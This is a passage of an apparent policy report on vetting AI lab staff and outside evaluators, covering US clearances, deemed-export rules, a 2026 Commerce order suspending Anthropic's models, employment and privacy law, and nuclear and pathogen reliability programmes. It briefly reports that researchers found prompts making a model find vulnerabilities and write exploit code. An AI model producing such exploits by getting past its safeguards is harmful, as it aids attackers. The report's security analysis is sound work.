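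Guideline C, foreign preference, concerns her own actions. Since 2017 it has stated that holding a second citizenship, or using its rights, is not disqualifying without a real conflict of interest or an attempt at concealment. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, called this revision the only major change from the previous rules. She got her Turkish citizenship by birth, which the guideline lists as a mitigating factor. But she must disclose the passport, and she must use her American one when she enters or leaves the United States.

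Applying for or holding a job with a foreign government also counts as a concern under Guideline C. The rule is presumably aimed at jobs in ministries and armies, but some of the most relevant experience in AI safety comes from government work. An American who had spent two years testing models at the UK's AI Security Institute would have to explain that job to an adjudicator. She would probably succeed, because one of the listed mitigating conditions is that the country poses a low risk. A colleague who had worked for a state laboratory in China would find it much harder.

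The government publishes decisions in disputed cases without naming the applicants. In one from the Department of Defense (2017), officials sent an applicant a "statement of reasons", the formal notice of a preliminary decision to refuse, because of connections with Afghanistan. The applicant replied 18 days later and asked for a hearing, and an administrative judge granted eligibility. The case concerned access to sensitive rather than classified information, but the judge applied the same guideline on foreign influence used for security clearances.

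Disputes can also take a long time to resolve. In one case (Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2006), the office turned down an applicant under Guidelines B and C in October 2004. The applicant, who had no lawyer, won before a judge the following July, but the government appealed, and the appeal board did not rule until February 2006, sixteen months after the original notice. AI researchers often have relatives, degrees and co-authors in several countries, so they may be more likely than other applicants to face this kind of scrutiny.

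### How long it takes

Average times, given here in days, depend heavily on which cases the government counts. For years agencies reported only the fastest 90% of cases, but in 2026 they began to report all of them. The contractor figures come from a DCSA presentation reported by ClearanceJobs, and the others come from the Performance Accountability Council.

| What the figure measures | Period | Moderate risk, including Secret | High risk, including Top Secret |
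|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, fastest 90% | July to September 2025 | 109 | 220 |
| Whole process, fastest 90% | January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Investigation alone, fastest 90% | April to June 2026 | 49 | 67 |
| Investigation alone, all cases | April to June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, all cases, Defense Department contractors | Latest in 2026 | 197 | 243 |

Top Secret processing has become faster since early 2025. It had slowed between 2022 and 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. In early 2025 agencies needed 206 days for the fastest 90% of new cases, against a goal of 114. By early 2026 they needed 148, but the council has since set a target of 75.

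The contractor figures are probably the best guide for AI researchers, most of whom work for companies and nonprofits. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, of which opening the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Adjudication also takes longer than the investigation for Secret clearances. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. Even if software reduced the investigation to nothing, the average contractor would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance. A separate service already automates adjudication for some agencies, but only in less complex cases, which are unlikely to include a researcher whose brother works in a foreign ministry.

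Model evaluations take much less time than clearances, from METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to Apollo's four-month agreement with the same company. At the average processing time, a Top Secret clearance applied for on 16 November 2026, the day of the Apollo agreement, would have come through in mid-July 2027, about four months after the work was due to end. A Secret clearance would have come through at the start of June.

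Doing the slow check in advance, as the British accreditation scheme does, would help here too, because someone who already holds a clearance can change employers quickly. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone already cleared at the same or a higher level takes about two days. A standing pool of cleared evaluators would therefore be practical, but it would favour established organisations and people who have already worked for the government. The preliminary determination would also be worth copying. A developer could let researchers query a model after a three-week check, but withhold permission to read the weights until the full investigation was complete.

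DCSA's backlog of pending investigations fell from about 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the middle of the year. The rise is partly due to continuous vetting, the monitoring of people who already hold clearances. Cases in which investigators had to follow up an alert tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. This work takes up investigators who would otherwise be vetting new applicants, and any AI scheme that used both kinds of check would need staff for both.

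These numbers may be unreliable. The council's two documents for the same quarter give different queue sizes, 121,000 cases in one and more than 152,000 in the other, and different times, 67 and 60 days, for what appears to be the same high-risk investigation stage. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment site, reports that a Government Accountability Office review in December 2025 found 86% of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate. The article is a secondary source, but the figure is consistent with the contradictions in the council's own documents. In all the sources, the process takes several months for most people.

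### Why most AI researchers can't get one

SEAD 4 defines classified information as information the government has formally determined to need protection from disclosure under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, the law on nuclear secrets. A private company's model weights don't meet that definition, so no agency had a reason to open a clearance case on METR's researcher before he went to Anthropic.

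A developer can get some of its own people cleared by taking on classified government work. Gekker and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly handle classified information in partnerships with government agencies. Clearances would also let the companies receive classified warnings about the spies who target them. But a clearance obtained for one contract doesn't govern who may open the weights of a commercial model, and an outside evaluator with no part in the contract wouldn't get one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of protections against the most capable states, similarly concludes that private vetting has limits and that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or new legislation to protect against such attackers.

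SEAD 4's guidelines also apply to "sensitive positions", jobs in which someone could seriously harm national security whether or not they see classified material. Contractors can hold these positions, and the applicant with connections in Afghanistan was applying for access of roughly this kind. As the definition is written, the government could treat reading the weights of a dangerous model as sensitive work and investigate the people who do it without classifying anything. But the position has to be within a federal agency or in support of one. That would cover people who test models for the government, but not a nonprofit invited in by a developer unless an agency made the visit part of its own work.

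Citizenship is the other barrier. The applicant must be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", and Guideline C is written for Americans who may also hold another nationality. Guideline B treats close contact with foreign citizens as a possible weakness, and a French or Indian researcher without American citizenship is a foreign citizen herself, as are her parents and old friends. Even if she is entirely honest and has no contact with any intelligence service, she may still be unable to show that she would put American interests above those of her own country, and she may not want to.

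The Census Bureau's scheme is more open than a security clearance, because it requires only three years' residence and a promise to protect the data from a foreign researcher. The same requirements would be reasonable for someone who studies a company's model. An outside evaluator needs to keep secrets and follow site rules, and can do both without preferring the United States to other countries. A clearance therefore tests for more than the work requires, at least while only a company owns the secrets.

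### Whether to classify the weights

If the government classified the weights of the most capable models, the first barrier would disappear immediately. Everyone who could open the files, including the developer's own engineers, would need a clearance and would undergo investigation and continuous vetting. The case for classification rests on the threat from foreign states. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technical jobs at American companies. Ordinary commercial checks cover criminal records and past employment, but would not reveal that an applicant was in debt to someone abroad.

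The paper also argues that companies will spend too little on protecting their weights from hostile states, because they pay the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. It estimates that full protection against the best-resourced states would take at least five years and need the government's help, including counterintelligence support and secure sites. It describes the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear secrets, as a natural partner. None of this strictly requires classification, and the paper itself proposes adapting clearance procedures to private laboratories. The more than 20 experts consulted for the paper ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, would profit from some of the paper's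 other recommendations.

The strongest objection to classification is its effect on staff. A developer would have to take every engineer without a clearance off the model, for months if they are American and perhaps permanently for many foreigners. The queue could absorb the new applicants, since a thousand more cases would add less than 1% to DCSA's backlog. The harm would come from losing people in the middle of a project and from foreign specialists choosing to work elsewhere. Some of the best researchers might even go to the rival country whose progress in AI worries the government. Gekker and colleagues, who favour stronger vetting, concede that overly restrictive rules can slow research and make laboratories less attractive to talented people.

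Applicants also have reason to worry about how the government handles their answers. Czyz recalls that in 2015 intruders got into federal systems that held the vetting files of over 22 million people. A file listing a researcher's debts, psychiatric treatment and relatives abroad would be very useful to the kind of state the clearance is meant to keep out.

Classifying model weights would also make it harder to publish evaluations. OpenAI could already redact the public summary of METR and Redwood's review. If the weights were classified, an official would also have to decide whether findings drawn from them were secret, and evaluators who disagreed could not simply publish and accept the loss of a contract. This would weaken independent evaluation, which is useful largely because people outside the company can read the results. Officials would also have to declare the model's answers unclassified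 while protecting its weights, because millions of people, many of them abroad, would still be using it.

Secure rooms can provide some of the benefit of clearances on their own. Governments keep their most sensitive material in a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility), a soundproofed room that blocks radio signals and where phones are not allowed. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that outside auditors examine models in such rooms. They cite a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of another firm to which Mistral had given the complete model. Developers could respond to such leaks by letting auditors only send prompts, but the three argue that these audits would be poor, because auditors need to work with a model's internals to find many of its faults. In a SCIF, auditors could have full access to the weights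 but would find it very hard to take them away.

Their proposal sets no nationality requirement for auditors and does not require anyone to classify the model, so it would avoid most of the damage to foreign staff and to publication. The three say they don't know whether working in such a room would slow auditors by 20% or by a factor of ten. They suggest borrowing existing SCIFs, such as those at universities, to save on construction. That could bring back the citizenship problem, since whoever runs a SCIF may be unwilling to admit people without clearances. A new room on the developer's premises would be a safer choice for an international team. They also describe a milder version, a locked-down laptop that can only display what the developer's system sends it. OpenAI's on-site devices for METR and Redwood were a step in that direction.

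A secure room protects much less against someone who wants to alter a model or learn how the company trained it. For these cases, Gekker and colleagues describe an option in which the government carries out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The Census Bureau's researchers already go through a similar process to see confidential but unclassified data. The search for foreign intelligence links is also the hardest part for a company to do itself, because the relevant records belong to the intelligence agencies.

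This approach has two advantages over classification. An agency could check a French researcher for ties to hostile intelligence services without requiring her to be loyal to the United States, and she could publish her findings under whatever terms she had agreed with the developer. But the Census Bureau can use DCSA because it is a federal agency protecting its own data, which an AI company is not. Congress would probably have to authorise the checks, decide which developers and evaluators could request them, and give rejected researchers a way to appeal. It would also have to decide how much the company may learn about the reasons for a rejection, some of which could be classified.

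## Vetting by the laboratories themselves: export control and employment law

Until Congress acts, AI companies can screen people only by the means available to any employer. They can confirm an applicant's identity and right to work, call former employers, and pay a firm to search public records. They can also compare the applicant's name with the government's published lists of people and organisations under sanctions or export restrictions, but they can't make a foreign bank or university answer their questions.

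The companies disclose little about how extensively they vet staff. Anthropic tells applicants in a privacy notice that it needs their government-issued identification number to verify their identity and right to work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which Anthropic described its personnel vetting as strict. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

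Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people had tried, and would keep trying, to get jobs there under false identities. A false identity defeats most ordinary checks because the clean-looking references and records belong to somebody else. Outside researchers are another weak point, since the developer may be relying on whatever checks a small nonprofit made when it hired them.

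### Deemed exports

US export law gives companies a reason to ask about nationality. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California who shows a Chinese colleague a controlled method of making chips has exported it to China.

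The legal definition of "foreign person" excludes US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum. It therefore covers a Canadian on a temporary work visa but not someone born in Tehran who has a green card.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, explains how licensing works for foreign staff at AI companies. The employer files a separate application for each person, including a résumé, and officials assess the risk of diversion, which is the risk that the technology will reach someone the government wants to keep it from. BIS can attach conditions to a licence. While the application is pending, the employer must keep the person away from the controlled work. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the stricter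 International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them, the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

The Commerce rules explicitly covered model weights for a short time. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in certain favoured countries. A visiting fellow or contractor might not have qualified for the exemption.

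Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed the control on weights. The replacement rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers chips and the remote use of data centres. Developers now have to work out for themselves how the general rules apply to weights.

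Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can also be controlled technology. A tester who gets an unreleased model to give a good explanation of how to make a nerve agent may have received controlled information just by typing questions. The risk under export law therefore doesn't always rise with the access level. An AL1 tester on a weapons evaluation might need a licence when an AL2 researcher who studies how the model refuses requests does not.

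### What goes into a technology control plan

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have managed deemed exports for decades with technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may have access to controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security lists six elements that BIS looks for in a plan. Here is how they might apply to an Indian chemist from a British evaluator who spends a month at an American developer testing whether an unreleased model helps people make chemical weapons:

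- Management commitment. A senior executive takes responsibility for the plan and gives the compliance staff authority to stop the chemist's work.
- Physical security. Her badge opens the test room and little else. Some companies already divide their buildings this way. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit its Superintelligence Lab.
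- Information security. Companies in other industries log who opened which file. Khawam and Schnabel want AI developers to log prompts and answers, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file.
- Personnel screening. The developer checks her nationality, her immigration status and the government's lists, and for work this sensitive it also looks at her ties to countries of concern.
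- Training. She learns which kinds of answer the law controls, whom she may discuss them with, and when to stop and report.
- Self-evaluation. The developer audits whether people follow the plan, and uses its logs to report violations to the government.

A plan doesn't replace a licence, so if the tests are likely to produce controlled information, the developer has to apply before the chemist starts. The decision could easily come after her month is over. Developers also can't always predict whether an answer would fall under the Commerce rules or the stricter ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep Chinese nationals off work designed to draw out weapons information, but not off the model in general.

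### The Anthropic case, June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied deemed-export rules to the mere use of a model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners who do defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same.

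Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company to get a licence before any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He expressly included deemed exports. He cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over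 AI Models*.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, whom the company could have identified far more easily than foreign customers because it already checks its employees' right to work. Anthropic and much of the press spoke of "foreign nationals", but if Lutnick was using "foreign person" as the regulations define it, staff with green cards were exempt.

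The order would also have applied to outside evaluators. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before its release, and under the letter most of them would have needed a licence to use the model again.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The law firm considered the use of both powers novel. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as not being an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The second power also covers only certain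 countries, yet the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, four House members asked whether the department had skipped the interagency and public-notice steps that the law sets for controls on emerging technologies, and whether it had sent a similar letter to any other developer (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026).

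Lutnick relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Access for a foreign researcher at an unlisted evaluator would still have required a licence, and Fable stayed restricted for everyone. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day.

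In return, Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about safeguards and joint research. None of its published commitments concerned staff vetting. The government had shut out foreign employees because of a jailbreak that customers could use, and it let them back in once the company had dealt with it.

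No similar letter to another developer has become public. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June order had not needed an interagency review. He also said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes this as a government request, not an export order. In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked whether the administration would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how it would avoid disrupting foreign employees who posed no risk.

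### Scaling the checks to the access

The June order treated everyone without American citizenship or residence alike. Khawam and Schnabel propose in Just Security that vetting should depend on how much harm a person could do. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against the government's lists. People who query unreleased models, or who run cyber evaluations and tests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the company would assess them against an adapted version of the government's 13 guidelines for clearances.

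Under this scheme, most evaluators admitted in 2026 would fall into the middle group. Apollo's team works with unreleased models, and METR samples from checkpoints of a model still in training. An interpretability researcher who reads activations through an interface could also stay in the middle group, but would move up if she could copy the weights file or edit the model in use.

The review of foreign contacts comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR, which covers foreign companies and other organisations that receive American defence articles and employ people of several nationalities. Under this section, nationality alone doesn't prohibit access. The employer can rely on a clearance from its own government or screen its staff for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with those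 countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. The regulation presumes that an employee with substantive contacts is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

The test suits outside evaluators because a private employer can apply it and, unlike a clearance, it doesn't assess loyalty. A French researcher with no ties to a restricted country would pass, but one with a consulting business in Beijing would not, even though a passport check would clear both.

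For Chinese researchers, the test may have much the same effect as a nationality bar. Someone who grew up in Shanghai, telephones her parents every week and flies home each New Year has both regular travel and continuing contact. Clearance adjudicators could weigh those ties against fifteen years of living in America, but the ITAR presumption gives a private employer no such discretion. If developers adopt the test, they would do better to treat contacts as a reason to look further. Khawam and Schnabel seem to want something like this, since they say contacts and conduct should decide the outcome.

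The test also depends on what people choose to disclose. A company can ask for a list of trips and business interests, but it has few ways to discover omissions, and a trained agent would leave out anything that would raise concern.

### Limits in employment and privacy law

Many of the large American developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits background checks. An employer that buys a report on someone's character and history from an outside firm must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and let them request a copy. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy who read one would learn what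 the investigators had found and missed.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around this. The government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs. Either would remove a safeguard for innocent people, who may need to see a report to point out that it confuses them with someone of the same name. A confidential recommendation would need an appeal procedure, like the one for clearances.

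Federal law also restricts how a company may use vetting results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The Act doesn't give people on temporary visas that protection, though Title VII still covers them.

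Both laws make exceptions for requirements that come from the government. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone who hasn't met the terms of a national security programme under a statute or executive order. The immigration law permits a citizenship rule if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A developer that decided by itself to hire only Americans would therefore take a serious legal risk, but a developer following a government order to do so might be safe. Export law doesn't justify rejecting an Iranian refugee, because it doesn't treat refugees as foreign persons. The need for a licence also doesn't justify refusing to hire anyone from a particular country.

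These statutes mainly protect a company's own applicants and employees. A developer that rejects a member of METR's team isn't refusing to hire them, so it is less clear what claim that researcher would have. An evaluator that chose its staff to suit the developer's preferences would be a more obvious target for a complaint.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what employers may ask applicants as well as how they make decisions. An employer needs a legal basis for any personal data it collects and may collect only what the purpose requires. Applicants' consent is a weak basis, because few people feel free to refuse a prospective employer. Nationality is ordinary personal data, but the regulation generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin, political opinions or health unless a listed exception applies. A private company may process criminal records only where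 EU or national law authorises it. People can also ask for a copy of the data held on them.

A questionnaire modelled on American clearance forms, with questions about crime, psychological conditions and allegiance, would be hard to justify in France or Germany without a specific national law. A developer could still check identity, qualifications, conflicts of interest and sanctions lists. An American company that wants to vet a European evaluator's staff more thoroughly would probably have to ask the staff's own government to do it.

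### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June, a week before the Anthropic order, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which offers companies help with personnel vetting. According to a summary published by Mondaq, it gives the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help also includes threat intelligence, joint exercises, shared research and protection for data centres.

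An agency could check the names of a developer's staff or visiting evaluators against intelligence records, which companies can't search. But the memorandum is addressed to government officials and doesn't entitle companies to a check or researchers to an answer.

The 120 days ran out on 3 October. There is little public evidence that any agency has started vetting people for an AI company under the memorandum. In late November, the Financial Times was still describing companies that hired former intelligence officers to do their own security work.

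Companies also have reasons to hesitate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* notes that the same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The memorandum followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In a court filing quoted in JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's many Chinese employees increased the "degree of adversarial risk". A company whose foreign employees have been cited as a risk may not want to send the Pentagon a list of them.

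### Nationality bars and the need for foreign researchers

The Pentagon's filing contains the most serious argument for excluding people by nationality. China's National Intelligence Law obliges its citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so a researcher who doesn't want to spy could still be legally required to help, and officials could enforce that duty through relatives in China. An interview can't rule out this risk, because the demand may not have been made yet. A nationality rule also takes little time or money to apply and doesn't require access to intelligence records.

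Recent cases have strengthened the demand for such rules. The former Google engineer was convicted in January, and in early October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports both cases alongside the views of Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First, who wants tighter federal safeguards on foreign staff. She points out that a spy can learn a great deal about a company's research and partners without stealing a model. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of the president's executive order of 2 June.

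Alfozan's case is weaker support than it looks. He is a Saudi citizen but a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so he isn't a "foreign person" under export law, and the June order, read literally, would not have affected his access. A rule that covered him would have to cover other permanent residents too. It would exclude many more people and, unless the government imposed it, would conflict directly with the ban on citizenship discrimination.

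A wide bar would do serious harm. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. They also cite a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure shows how many people a bar would remove. Many foreign-born researchers are now citizens or permanent residents, and an American who studied in London counts as foreign-educated. But even a bar limited to temporary visa holders would cut off the route by which most future permanent residents arrive, and China actively recruits among the people such a bar would turn away.

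Outside evaluators would lose proportionally more, since developers would have to exclude bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute almost completely. A citizenship bar would do the least damage if it applied only to people who can move weights or change a model in use, because developers need very few such people and hardly any visitors need that access. Even then, a company can't safely adopt the bar on its own initiative, because American law lets developers restrict people based on their contacts and conduct but requires the government's instruction to restrict them by citizenship.

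## Monitoring people after they are admitted

Checks of citizenship, employment history and foreign contacts can become outdated as a person's circumstances change. A researcher may fall deep into debt within a year, come to resent a manager who buried her findings, or befriend someone at a conference who takes an unusual interest in her work. Even if nothing about her changes, officials in the country where her parents live may begin to threaten them. The American clearance system deals with part of this through continuous vetting, which uses computers to find arrests and unpaid loans but does not detect grudges or threats.

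If problems start at random times, even a perfect annual check leaves them undetected for six months on average, and a check every three years leaves them undetected for eighteen. Apollo's team has only four months at OpenAI, so an annual review might not come due before they leave. For visits that short, a developer has to rely on measures triggered by events, such as colleagues reporting anything odd and a manager who can stop the work the same day.

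Two American programmes combine regular reviews with measures of this kind. They cover people who handle nuclear weapons and people who handle dangerous pathogens.

### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for building the country's nuclear warheads, runs the Human Reliability Program for its staff and contractors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* defines reliability narrowly, as a person's ability to follow security and safety rules.

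People must join the programme if their job gives them access to nuclear explosives or to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, or if they know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments. Managers can nominate other jobs that could seriously affect national security, but they must first look for another control, such as a physical barrier, that would make this unnecessary.

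Applicants need a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's equivalent of Top Secret, and must not have used a hallucinogen in the past five years. They then go through four reviews, which the department repeats at least every twelve months.

The supervisor's review draws on personal knowledge of how the person behaves at work. Supervisors must report signs such as repeated money trouble, deceit, hostility towards colleagues, unusual stress or a marked change in mood, most of which would never appear in a database.

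In the medical review, a physician and a psychologist assess the person against a written analysis of the job. Newcomers take a psychological test, which is repeated every three years, and have an interview, which is repeated every year. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before returning to normal duties. Participants must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment.

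A management official then considers both reviews together with the results of drug and alcohol tests. Everyone takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, and has two hours to report for each. The department also tests people after an accident, or when two managers agree there are grounds for suspicion. Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph.

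Lastly, a security specialist reviews the person's file. A concern that clearance officials have already resolved in the person's favour can still keep them out, so someone with a valid clearance can fail this review.

Between reviews, participants must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must take them off the work at once. The supervisor must also bar the person from the areas where the material is kept, even with an escort, and tell the management official within 24 hours.

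Removal at this stage is a precaution, not a finding of guilt, and isn't in itself a reason to stop someone's pay. The person gets written notice within five business days. If the management official finds nothing wrong, the supervisor must take the person back. Otherwise the case goes to a more senior official, who can order further steps, such as treatment, or recommend that the head of the site revoke the certification.

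After a revocation, the person has 20 working days to ask the site head to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. Either side can then appeal to an under secretary of the department. The rules favour the department, though. The person must show that the revocation was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reinstatement. The judge does not consider whether the person has reformed since the revocation, and any doubt counts against them.

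The distinction between suspending someone and judging them would be the most useful part for an AI developer to copy. If the only response to a concern about a visiting evaluator is to end the visit, an employee with a vague suspicion has good reason to keep quiet, because speaking up could ruin the evaluation and damage an innocent person's career. A short suspension with no finding of wrongdoing makes it easier to speak up, but it also lets a developer easily remove an evaluator who is about to find something embarrassing. The developer would therefore have to copy the deadlines, written reasons and appeal as well.

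Much of the medical side would be a poor fit. Random alcohol tests make sense for people who handle high explosives, where a moment's clumsiness can kill, but they are of very little use in predicting whether someone will copy a file. The hallucinogen rule would exclude researchers for conduct with no plausible connection to theft. A duty to disclose every course of treatment could discourage people from seeking help for depression or stress, which would make them a greater risk. Visitors from Europe could also object that the GDPR restricts the use of health data.

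In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for many of the department's regulations, including this programme's reliability rules, which would have lapsed after five years unless the department extended them. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after public objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim remains open.

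### Checks on people who handle select agents

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. Stealing a pathogen resembles stealing model weights because a thief can take a small sample and grow more, while the original stays in the freezer and nobody notices a loss. Many of the laboratories that hold select agents belong to universities, whose staff and visitors are far more varied than those of a warhead factory.

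The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, nobody may have access to select agents or toxins without approval from one of the two, and approval requires a security risk assessment first. People have access if they possess an agent or could get hold of one. By that standard, an engineer who can grant herself permission to open a weights file already has access to it, even if she never does.

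The assessment starts when a laboratory puts forward someone with a legitimate need. According to the FBI, the applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and analysts in its bioterrorism group search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person". They pass the result to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists the categories of restricted person. They are people who:

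- are under indictment for, or have a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- are fugitives from justice;
- use controlled drugs unlawfully;
- are in the United States unlawfully;
- have a past commitment to a mental institution, or a formal ruling of mental incapacity;
- are nationals of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents of the United States, or act for such a country's government;
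- have a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belong to a terrorist organisation or act for one.

Officials must refuse anyone on this list. They may also refuse someone if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power, or if public health or safety requires it. Applicants can appeal.

The nationality rule for pathogen research is much narrower than the one the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. The State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism has never included China, so a Chinese postdoctoral researcher's nationality would not stop her from working with anthrax bacteria, whereas the June order would have stopped her from using Fable 5 for any task. American policy on pathogens thus relies on a search for specific warning signs, backed by the intelligence agencies' suspicions,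 rather than a general bar on foreign nationals.

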